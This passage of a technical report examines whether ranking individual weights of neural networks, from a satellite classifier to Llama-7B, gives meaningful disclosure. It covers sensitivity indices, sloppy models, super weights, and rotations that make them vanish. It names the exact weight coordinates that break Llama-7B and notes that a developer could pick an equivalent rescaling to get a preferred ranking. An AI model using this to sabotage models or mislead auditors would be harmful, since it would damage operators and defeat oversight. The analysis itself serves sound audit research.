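The width of the range matters even if it is the same for all weights. A signal that passes through ten layers gets multiplied by ten weights in succession. Suppose, as a simplification, that the output is the product of L independent factors, each with mean 1 and variance v. The mean square of each factor is 1 + v, so the mean square of the product is (1 + v)ᴸ and its variance is (1 + v)ᴸ − 1. If one factor moves and the others stay at their average of 1, the output varies by v. The first-order indices therefore add up to

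Lv / ((1 + v)ᴸ − 1)

For ten factors, the results are:

| Standard deviation of each factor | v | Sum of the ten first-order indices | Total index of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 96 percent | 0.10 |
| 32 percent | 0.1 | 63 percent | 0.15 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 percent | 0.50 |

For the same product, an auditor who chose the narrowest range would report that the factors act almost separately, while one who chose the widest would report that nearly all of the effect comes from their interaction. A real network adds up many such paths and has non-linear steps between them, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but the results would still depend on the range chosen.

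These ten factors are identical, so they tie at every width. With unequal factors, widening a range can also reverse their ranking. *An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) gives an exact example with the formula (1 − x)/(1 + q), where x runs from 0 to 1. The first-order index of x is 0.996 when q runs from 0 to 1/9, but only 0.321 when q runs from 0 to 9, where the index of q is 0.509.

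Analysts of simulators also have to choose a range for each parameter. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on three environmental models. The methods produced generally similar rankings, but the choice of ranges was particularly critical. Some settings of the crop model produced plants with implausibly large leaf areas, so the team narrowed the ranges until the plants looked reasonable. This relied on an agronomist's knowledge of what a reasonable plant looks like, whereas nobody can tell from looking at a single network weight that 0.7 is reasonable and 0.9 is not.

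The auditor could reject any ranges that make a language model write nonsense, but many sets of ranges would still pass, because a large change in one weight may be harmless while small changes in thousands of others are not.

A more cautious auditor could try several sets of ranges and report only what holds for all of them. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) sets out a strict version of this test. A factor counts as robustly the most important only if its lowest index across the candidate distributions is higher than every other factor's highest index. In the neuron with weights of 0.1 and 2, neither weight passes, because the two tie under the first rule. The auditor also has to repeat the analysis for each candidate distribution and defend the choice of candidates.

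### Seven billion weights

Portone and colleagues stop at 174,128 weights. The arithmetic below is this report's own rough extrapolation from their figures to a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Pick-freeze with N = 1,000 would take about 7 trillion runs for 7 billion weights. The binning method uses the same N runs for any number of weights, but its noise cut-off would have to be very low to detect a weight of average influence. First-order indices add up to at most 1, so the average index of 7 billion weights is at most one seven-billionth, and the cut-off can't be higher than that.

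In the classifier analysis, the cut-off times the number of samples was 0.0000484 × 750,000, or about 36. If the cut-off keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of samples, reaching one seven-billionth requires 36 × 7 billion samples, or about 250 billion. Each sample is a complete test of a randomly disturbed copy of the model. At one test per second, this would take one machine about 8,000 years, or 10,000 machines nine or ten months. The classifier analysis did not reach the equivalent level for its own network, since its cut-off was eight times the highest possible average.

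The method takes much less computation when used to find exceptional weights. With a million samples, the cut-off would be about 0.00004, low enough to detect a weight that explained one ten-thousandth of the variance by itself. Whether a large model has any such weights depends partly on the ranges the auditor picks.

### Grouping the weights

Analysts can reduce the number of runs in several ways. The simplest is to treat all the weights in a layer as one factor. A language model with 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, then has 64 factors, and pick-freeze takes 66,000 runs. The result would be a statement such as "the second layer matters most". For the classifier, that statement would have captured much of what the list of 1,205 weights contains. It would not identify any single weight, and the auditor would still have to decide how far to vary a whole layer.

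*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) avoids inventing a range of values by varying activations instead of weights. One of the models it studies is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, and the paper treats each part as a group, which gives 24 groups. When the model processes a prompt, the researchers replace what one group adds to the residual stream with what it added for another prompt, and they measure how the model's preference for the right answer changes. The activations therefore vary only over values that the model produces on actual text. A weight has no such range of values because it is the same for every prompt.

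For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", for example, GPT-2 small correctly gave "Yahoo" the highest probability. The researchers then replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output for a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival, and "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. For each group, they averaged the squared change in score over 500 pairs of prompts and divided by twice the variance of the original scores, which is the pick-freeze formula for the total index.

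They also calculated the index with the group's output set to zero instead of swapped. For recalling facts, the first layer's MLP ranked first of the 24 groups when they swapped its output, ninth when they set it to zero, and thirteenth by a score based on derivatives. Wrong information from this MLP did more damage than none. The opposite was true in a task where the model had to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first layer's attention ranked first for recalling facts.

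Guo and colleagues checked their swap ranking by keeping the two highest groups and setting the other 22 to zero. GPT-2 small still gave the right answer for 70 percent of the prompts, compared with 57 percent when they kept the top two from the zeroing ranking. The swap ranking is therefore informative, but it holds only for this task, one position in the text and one way of choosing the second prompt. The indices only approximate true Sobol' indices because the groups' activations are not independent. Some came out above 1, which is impossible for a true index, and the researchers excluded those groups from their interpretation.

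Others who calculate Sobol' indices for fairly large networks also vary something other than weights. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) apply a few kinds of edit to the input pictures at once, and anyone can see what each kind does to a picture. They calculate how much of each internal unit's variance comes from each kind of edit in the well-known image classifiers AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18.

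### Replacing the model with a faster one

The analyst can also calculate the indices on a surrogate, a fast approximation like Francom and Nachtsheim's emulator. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) uses a polynomial surrogate to score an image classifier's inputs.

For weights, the most attractive version comes from hydrology. Yeste, Melsen and colleagues, in *Technical note*, fitted surrogates to three river models with 5, 9 and 13 parameters. They then randomly reordered the values of one parameter and measured how much the surrogate's squared error increased. For independent inputs and an exact surrogate, this increase is linked to the total index:

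Tᵢ = (increase in mean squared error) / (2 × variance of the output)

The method doesn't require control over individual parameters in the original model, so it could in principle have given Portone and colleagues the total indices they were missing. With random forests and small neural networks as surrogates, it reproduced the ranking and relative size of the total indices for all three river models. With a linear surrogate, the quality of the results depended on how close to linear the river model was.

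Yeste and colleagues stress that the indices are reliable only if the surrogate reproduces the original model well. Such a surrogate is hard to build for a large network. Even the simplest kind, a linear formula, has one coefficient per weight. Fitting 7 billion coefficients generally takes at least 7 billion runs of the model, unless the analyst assumes that nearly all of them are zero. But the analysis is partly meant to find out whether most weights are unimportant. A linear surrogate also has no interactions, so it could not supply the ones missing from the classifier's list. A surrogate flexible enough to imitate a language model would presumably be another large neural network.

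### Gradient scores

Derivatives take much less computation. The algorithm that trains a neural network can calculate the derivative of an output with respect to every weight at once, with little more computation than running the model a few times. This makes it practical to score each of 7 billion weights.

Researchers often average squared derivatives over many inputs, which gives the Fisher information. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) gives the formula for a model whose predictions f have normally distributed errors with variance σ². The entry for weights h and k is

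F(h, k) = (1/σ²) × sum over the data of (∂f/∂wₕ)(∂f/∂wₖ)

When h and k are the same weight, the entry is a score for that weight alone. A high score means that a tiny change in the weight noticeably changes the predictions.

These scores are closely related to Sobol' indices. If the weights vary very little, the change in an output is approximately the sum of each weight's change times its derivative. With gᵢ for the derivative and sᵢ for the standard deviation of weight i, the first-order index becomes

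Sᵢ = gᵢ²sᵢ² / (sum of gₖ²sₖ² over all the weights)

For very small ranges, an analyst can get all the first-order indices from derivatives, without random sampling. This method might have produced much the same list for the satellite network, where the separate effects seem to account for most of the variance. The classifier's errors were large enough to cut its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the derivative approximation is less likely to hold for that network.

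The formula still depends on the range through sᵢ. Ranking weights by squared derivative alone sets every sᵢ to the same value, which is the first of the two rules for the neuron with weights of 0.1 and 2. *Causal Geometry* (2020) raises this objection to rankings based on the Fisher information, which implicitly assume that people can vary all the parameters equally well.

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes in a four-factor example that local rankings depend on the starting values. This matters less for a trained network. The latent period in CovidSim is uncertain, so an analyst has to consider other values, but a finished model has one set of weights, and derivatives at that point describe the model people use. However, a derivative gives the effect of a tiny adjustment that nobody intends to make. Removing a weight may be a large change, so the derivative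 doesn't show what would happen without it or whether other weights would make up for the loss.

### Influential combinations of weights

Scoring weights one at a time can also hide the fact that they compensate for each other. Suppose a loan network receives an applicant's income for this year and for last year, and the two are the same for everyone in the data. A neuron that multiplies them by w₁ and w₂ then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. With both incomes set to 1 and σ² = 1, one applicant's Fisher information is a table with a 1 in every position:

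| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 |

Raising w₁ by 5 and lowering w₂ by 5 changes nothing, even though each weight scores 1 on its own and so looks influential. The eigenvectors of the table are the combinations of weights that act independently of each other, and the eigenvalues measure the strength of each combination's effect. The eigenvalue is 2 for moving both weights together and 0 for moving them in opposite directions.

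Researchers who study "sloppy models" call the influential combinations of parameters stiff and the others sloppy. They developed the idea for biochemical models with dozens of unknown reaction rates. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives examples in which the eigenvalues differ by a factor of more than a million. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so these models were over a thousand times more sensitive to some combinations than to others. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) concludes that a fairly small number of stiff combinations control the main features of such a model's behaviour.

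People can often interpret the combinations when the parameters have names. *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations* (2022) examines a model of rabbits, foxes and a threatened mammal. Only a few parameters seemed to matter for the fit to the data when considered one by one. The stiff combinations showed that the data also tightly constrained the ratio between each species' fastest rates of increase and decrease. An ecologist who has measured one of these rates can use the ratio to estimate the other.

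Neural networks have the same pattern. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of eigenvalues in typical networks are vanishingly small. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) reports about as many stiff directions in a deep image classifier as there were classes. These results are the best argument for ranking combinations of weights, because they suggest that a short list can cover most of the influence. For CovidSim, three parameters explained at least half of the variance, but no similarly short list of single weights did this for the Sandia classifier.

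Each stiff combination on the list is a direction in the space of 7 billion weights, so writing it down takes 7 billion coefficients, as many numbers as the model itself. It may not be possible to leave most of them out, because Bauer and colleagues find that the sloppy directions in their systems generally do not line up with individual components. In a network of genes that guides fruit fly development, for example, many combinations of settings can change with little effect, but this does not mean that the fly can do without any one gene.

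The choice of scale matters here too. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories* points out that expressing the same model in different parameters changes the eigenvalues. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) defines sloppiness relative to a chosen measure of distance between parameter settings. The 2007 paper used logarithms of reaction rates, so that equal percentage changes count equally. This is sensible for quantities that are always positive, but weights can be negative or zero.

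Mao and colleagues argue that the short list mainly reflects the task. Real images, sounds and texts contain many measurements that rise and fall together, like the two incomes, so many combinations of weights have almost no effect on a network's predictions. In the experiments they build on, image classifiers with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights passed through similar sets of predictions during training. Fifty dimensions captured 98 percent of the differences between these predictions, even though the networks differed in design and training method. If they are right, a list of stiff combinations would reveal more about the training data than about any particular set of weights.

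A combination could still be informative if someone worked out what it does, for example that it makes a classifier more likely to answer "cat". With ten classes and about ten stiff directions, a researcher could test them all. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so if the same pattern held, researchers would have tens of thousands of directions to describe.

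## One weight that disables a language model, and how to make it disappear

No short list of weights accounted for most of the variation in the Sandia image classifier's accuracy. Some language models, however, stop working if a single weight is removed. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of a model's nearly seven billion weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. An engineer can rewrite the same model so that no single weight has this effect, while every answer stays the same. This weakens what looks like the best possible case for parameter-level disclosure, a list with one entry that anyone who has the model can check.

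### Finding the weight with one prompt

Yu and colleagues' main example is Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token. In each layer, the MLP computes about 11,000 activations from the stream, one per neuron. A matrix called the down projection turns these activations into 4,096 outputs, each a weighted sum of all the activations. The model then adds the outputs to the stream.

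The researchers ran the model on one short prompt and looked for extreme values in the inputs and outputs of this matrix. In the third layer, the activation of neuron 7003 and output 3968 were both huge. Neuron 7003 feeds all 4,096 outputs, but only output 3968 stood out, so the weight connecting the two must be unusually large. The researchers then set that weight to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk, because a model may have several super weights.

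They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
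| Super weight set to zero, large activation put back | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 weights in the control were larger than the super weight, so size alone would not have identified it. Random guessing would average about 29 percent on these tests, not far below the damaged model's 35 percent. The damaged model did worst on a test of supplying the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent, while the most likely next word without the super weight was "the", at 9 percent.

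Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of the super weights in about a dozen open models. Most have no more than three, but Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini has six. Further training to follow instructions did not change the super weights' locations in the two models they checked.

### Later tests on other models

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five of the listed models, and all five broke down. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. They also ran the model on 1,000 passages and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activations on every passage, so the effect does not depend on choosing a particular prompt.

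The measured damage depends on the test. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73 to 60 percent. A model can answer such questions by scoring the right answer above three wrong ones, which it may still do even when it can no longer write a sentence.

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that the phenomenon is not universal, because five other models showed no change. But they zeroed only the two largest weights in those models, and doing the same in Llama-7B was also harmless. The result is good evidence against ranking weights by size, but weak evidence that the five models have no super weights.

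*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) provides better evidence of exceptions. Wesel examined mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. He searched for super weights with Yu and colleagues' method and zeroed the candidates. Qwen3-MoE could no longer write coherent text, but three other models still could. The decisive weights were in three experts that, according to Wesel, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as indispensable. Some of his candidates appeared with the original demonstration prompt but not when he averaged over 100 varied prompts, so one prompt is not enough to identify super weights, at least in these models.

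### The large activation and its purpose

Much of the super weight's effect comes from the huge activation it creates. This activation stays in the residual stream through most of the later layers, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight shrinks the activation by 75 percent. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42 percent of its lost accuracy, but its perplexity hardly improved. The accuracy figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores behind it match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

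Other researchers have found the same locations using different methods. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) compares the sizes of the weights leading into each neuron and traces a large activation to neuron 7890 and stream entry 2533, the same coordinates that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the large activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

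Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain what the activation is for. Each unit of the attention part, called a head, has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. When none of them is relevant, the attention usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The huge activation occurs mostly on this token and is so much larger than the token's other activations that later layers receive nearly the same input from it in every text. Heads can then consistently send unneeded attention there. In the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered the activation when placed first, so the meaning of the word hardly matters.

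A model does not need these activations to work well. Sun and colleagues trained several models with 7 billion weights from scratch. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Rescaling the output of each attention and MLP part before adding it to the stream cut the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved the perplexity, to 9.8. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that suppressing these activations does no harm in some finished models.

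### What an auditor learns from a super weight

Suppose a bank uses Llama-7B to assess loan applications and truthfully reports that the weight from neuron 7003 to output 3968 in the third layer matters more than any other. A refused applicant learns nothing from this about why she was refused, because approvals and everything else the model writes depend on that weight just as much. Setting it to zero would make the model write nonsense rather than turn her refusal into an approval.

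An attempt to repair a damaged model suggests that the weight does not store what the model knows. In *Superweight surgery*, a blog post about OLMo-1B, an independent researcher zeroed one super weight, and perplexity on a sample of text rose from 17 to 2,884. The model completed "Tokyo is in" with "the ocean". The researcher then froze all the weights and trained a small correction to one row of the same matrix, using the intact model's predictions as a guide. Perplexity fell to 25, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan. One row is far too small to hold all the knowledge that came back, so most of it must have remained elsewhere in the model.

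The correction spread the repair over many other weights instead of restoring the old one, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the result much worse. So even when removing a weight is catastrophic, other weights may be able to replace it. The researcher also noticed that the damaged model did especially badly on words about lobsters, crabs and the North Sea, and tentatively suggested that the weight serves a marine concept. That seems unlikely because the weight acts on every text, but it shows how easily someone can read meaning into a damaged model's errors.

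What the auditor does learn is where the model is fragile. A fault in the computer's memory at this one address could disable it.

### The same outputs from different weights

The super weight also fails a condition that CovidSim's latent period met, which is that a ranking should survive a harmless rewriting of the code. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. The simplest example has two weights:

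y = a·relu(b·x)

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, y is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Setting a = 20 and b = 0.3 gives the same function.

| At x = 1 | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 20, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Derivative with respect to a | 3 | 0.3 |
| Derivative with respect to b | 2 | 20 |
| Change in output if a grows by 10 percent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
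| Change in output if b grows by 10 percent | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If influence is measured by derivatives, a is the more influential weight in one version and b is in the other. A company could publish whichever version has the ranking it prefers, and nobody could tell from the model's answers which one it had published.

The last two rows show that using relative changes fixes the problem in this case. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses a relative score, the weight multiplied by its derivative. In a neuron with several inputs, the score differs from weight to weight, but rescaling the neuron doesn't change any of the scores.

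Removing a weight also has the same effect after rescaling, because setting a to zero makes the output zero in both versions. In Llama-7B, an engineer could make neuron 7003's activation ten times larger and divide all the weights leading out of it by ten. The super weight would then rank lower by size, but removing it would do exactly the same damage. Engineers use this kind of rescaling to make models easier to compress, but according to *DFRot* (2024), it only moves extreme values from the activations into the weights. Eliminating those values requires a different change.

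### Rotating the residual stream

The numbers in the residual stream are coordinates, and an engineer can choose new axes for them. In two dimensions, turning the axes by 45 degrees can change a vector's coordinates from (8, 0) to (5.66, 5.66). The vector's length is still 8, but both coordinates now contribute to it.

To do this to a language model, the engineer picks a rotation matrix Q and applies it to every weight matrix that writes to the stream. Every matrix that reads from the stream gets the reverse rotation, written Qᵀ. If x is the old stream vector and W a matrix that reads it, the result is

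(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

because Q and Qᵀ cancel. The engineer merges both rotations into the stored weights, so the new model file has the same size and shape as the old one.

A Hadamard matrix is a convenient choice for Q because all its entries have the same size. For a stream of width d, each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d, which is 1/64 or −1/64 for a width of 4,096. Suppose a neuron writes to only one coordinate of the stream, through a single weight w. After the rotation, it writes to all 4,096 coordinates, through weights of w/64 or −w/64. Together these weights are as strong as w, since 4,096 × (w/64)² = w². But none of them is decisive, because setting any one to zero lowers the neuron's effect on the old coordinate by only w/4,096 and changes each of the other old coordinates by an equally small amount. In a real model, the neuron's other weights are not zero, so each new weight also contains a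 small share of those.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a related idea as a defence against memory faults. They rotated the inputs to individual layers rather than the whole residual stream. Changing a single bit of one weight could make the original models fail catastrophically, but after the rotation it took thousands of bit changes to reproduce the same failures.

Engineers usually rotate models for a different reason, to compress them. Storing each number in 4 bits allows only 16 values. In a simple scheme with seven steps on each side of zero, one activation of 70 makes each step 10 wide, so thousands of activations of about 1 all round to zero. A rotation over 4,096 coordinates spreads out the 70 so that it adds or subtracts only about 1.1 at each coordinate, which allows much smaller steps.

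Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, compressed Llama-2-70B to 4 bits in this way and kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tests. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, search for the best rotation instead of drawing one at random. By November 2026, rotation had become an important preprocessing step, according to *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026). A developer who publishes a compressed model may therefore have removed its super weights as a side effect.

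### When a rotation is exact

The rotation leaves the outputs unchanged only if the engineer deals with normalisation first. Before each attention or MLP part, a Llama model divides the stream vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained number, called a gain. The division still works after a rotation, because rotating a vector does not change its length. But the gains apply to the original coordinates, and scaling those before rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore multiply the gains into the next weight matrix before they rotate anything, which leaves only the division.

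The engineer also has to use the same coordinates throughout the stream, from the first matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, to the last, which turns vectors into predictions. If the engineer forgot to convert a matrix, it would receive its input in the wrong coordinates.

Rotating the stream does not rotate the neurons inside an MLP, because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. All 4,096 small weights therefore still lead out of neuron 7003, and an auditor who silenced that neuron would break the rotated model too. Ashkboos and colleagues also mix the neurons' activations, but this requires an extra operation each time the model runs. The rotation removes the decisive single weight from the file but leaves the neuron and the direction in which it writes, both of which are larger units than a weight.

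The two models match exactly only if the computer does not round. Liu, Zhao and colleagues applied 100 random rotations to Llama-2-7B and compressed each version by rounding its numbers to 4 bits. The best and worst versions differed by 13 percentage points in average accuracy, although all had computed the same function before rounding.

The objection that the original coordinates are special because training produced them has some merit. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites evidence that the transformer design itself barely favours any set of axes. The preference comes from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The paper also mentions a model with 1.4 billion weights that another team trained with a different algorithm and that did not develop the usual extreme activations.

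Chance largely determines which coordinates matter. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed used for training. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. A list of influential coordinates therefore describes only one training run, and Razavi and colleagues gave a similar warning about groups of neurons.

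### Scores that rank the same weights differently

An auditor who accepts the published file as it is still has to choose a score. Engineers who shrink models use several. Some rank weights by magnitude. Activation-aware methods multiply the magnitude by the typical size of the activation that the weight acts on. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the model's error. A neuron that simply adds up three inputs is enough to make them disagree:

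| Weight | Value | Input | Rank by magnitude | Rank by derivative of the sum | Rank by value × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each score ranks a different weight first. The last column shows how removing a weight changes this sum, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the result, and none of the three weights matters if those layers don't use the neuron's output.

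Real models show similar disagreements. Datta and colleagues removed small numbers of weights from three language models, choosing them by magnitude, by gradient or by their own score, the product of the two. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme product scores, out of some three billion, brought Llama-3.2-3B close to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number by magnitude or gradient did less damage. After losing 8,000 weights chosen by product score, Qwen3-4B answered a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. It still solved the problem when the same number of weights were chosen by magnitude or gradient.

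Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues picked are in the last layers, whereas nearly all the super weights that Yu and colleagues list are in early ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams studied different models. They also used different criteria. Datta's team looked for large products of weight and gradient, while Yu's team looked for weights that create huge activations.

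Compression gives another comparison. Datta and colleagues kept 5 or 10 percent of the weights at high precision, rounded the rest to 4 bits, and measured how many programming problems the model still solved:

| Rule for choosing the protected weights | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Magnitude | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Second derivatives | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Weight times gradient | 35.2% | 53.3% |

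In Llama, choosing by magnitude was hardly better than choosing at random, while the two rules that use derivatives protected weights that were clearly more useful. In Gemma, all four rules did about equally well, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

The weights a model most needs are not necessarily the best ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 weights that they had classed as super weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 61 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent, although they ran this comparison only once.

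These scores measure the effects of different operations on a weight, namely removing, nudging, rounding or training it. A legal requirement to give "the relevance of the different parameters" doesn't specify which of these effects to measure.

### Uses for a list tied to one file

A list of super weights is still useful to engineers, because everyone who downloads Llama-7B gets the same file, with the super weight in the same place. Yu and colleagues compressed models by simple rounding but kept the super weights and the large activations at full precision. For activations, the results were competitive with SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that needs sample data. Further training to follow instructions doesn't seem to change the super weights' coordinates, so the list is also useful to people who work with adapted versions.

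An operator can also use a list to protect a model against memory faults. Liu and Chen simulated random faults in OPT-125M, a small language model. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. When they traced representative failures to single bits, all the affected weights acted on the same extreme activation, number 706. An operator could keep a second copy of those weights and regularly compare the two. Publishing the coordinates might also help a saboteur, but keeping them secret offers little protection because anyone with the model file can find a super weight using a single prompt.

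*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) proposes using the patterns behind unusually large activations as a signature that identifies a model. Such a signature might reveal that a company has copied someone else's weights. But it would have to rely on more than coordinates, because the copier could rotate the model first.

All these users already have the weights. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, an official who receives only the coordinates in a confidential document can't do any of this.

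### A measure that does not depend on how the weights are written

Some measures are designed to give the same result however the weights are written. The best developed is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

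Roughly, it describes how much room there is around the trained weights. Take all nearby settings whose error exceeds the trained model's by less than a small amount ε, and call their total volume V. As ε shrinks, V shrinks approximately in proportion to a power of ε:

V ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the error is w² for a single weight w, the permitted settings lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval whose length is proportional to ε^0.5, so λ is 0.5. With two weights that each matter separately, the settings fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In ordinary statistical models, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, λ is half the number of parameters.

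The network y = a·relu(b·x) has two weights, but for positive x only their product matters. If the right product is 6, the error is proportional to (ab − 6)². The permitted settings form a thin band along the curve ab = 6, with a width proportional to √ε. So λ is 0.5 rather than 1, as if the network had one weight. λ is the same at (2, 3) and (20, 0.3), although the derivatives rank the two weights in opposite orders there.

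The same holds more generally. *The Local Learning Coefficient* equates the underlying quantity with a known invariant from algebraic geometry. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, the local coefficient stays the same when a model is rewritten in different parameters. For a large network, researchers can only estimate the coefficient, by sampling weights near the trained ones.

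In exchange for this stability, the coefficient gives no information about individual weights. It is one number for a whole model, and two models that approve different loan applicants can have the same coefficient.

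## Splitting the weights into components that can be described

The local learning coefficient describes a whole model, while a super weight is a single number. Some researchers are looking for something in between, a component that involves many weights and does one job that people can describe. If they found such components, a developer could say that one of them responds to opening brackets, and a reader could understand this without seeing the weight file.

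One group splits the weights of a trained model into components. Another trains models in which almost every weight is zero, so there are few nonzero weights to describe.

### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, a table made by multiplying every number in one list, u, by every number in another, v. The piece responds to a single input pattern, set by v, and produces a single output pattern, set by u.

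Suppose a layer of a loan network receives an applicant's income for this year and for last year, both measured from the average, and has these weights:

| | Income this year | Income last year |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
| Second output | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that there are only two kinds of applicant. Some have a steady high income, (1, 1), and the layer's outputs for them are (4, 4). Others have an income that rose from below average to above it, (1, −1), and their outputs are (2, −2). All four weights affect the outputs for both kinds, so it is hard to say what any one weight is for.

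The same matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces. Piece A has a 2 in all four places. Piece B has 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. For the steady applicant, A produces (4, 4) and B produces (0, 0). For the applicant whose income rose, A produces (0, 0) and B produces (2, −2). A therefore responds to the level of income and B to the change in income, and only one piece contributes to the output for each applicant.

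There are infinitely many other ways to split the matrix. Its two columns, for example, are also rank-one pieces, but each applicant would need both. The method favors A and B because it is designed to use as few pieces as possible for each input. If the applicants were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, it would favor the columns, so the best split depends on the data as well as the weights.

Removing a piece like this has the same effect before and after the rotation that made the super weight disappear, even though the rotation changes the numbers in the piece.

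### Removing the unnecessary pieces

The computer starts with random pieces and improves them by training. For each piece, a small helper network estimates how necessary the piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The computer then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimate and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. If the estimates are right, the network's output hardly changes.

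For the steady applicant, the right estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B. Multiplying B by 0.3 then doesn't change the output. If the helper network wrongly gave A a 0, multiplying A by 0.3 would cut the output from (4, 4) to (1.2, 1.2), and training would correct the estimate.

Meaningless pieces could easily pass a simpler test that switched off all the unnecessary pieces at once. The method could produce a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right answer for that example alone. These pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. They fail under random removal because many of the pieces for other examples stay partly switched on and make the answer wrong.

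Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared differences between the original weights and the sum of the pieces |
| Reconstruction | Changes in the output when pieces in all layers shrink at random |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same changes when pieces in only one layer shrink |
| Minimality | High estimates of necessity, added up as gᵖ over all the pieces |

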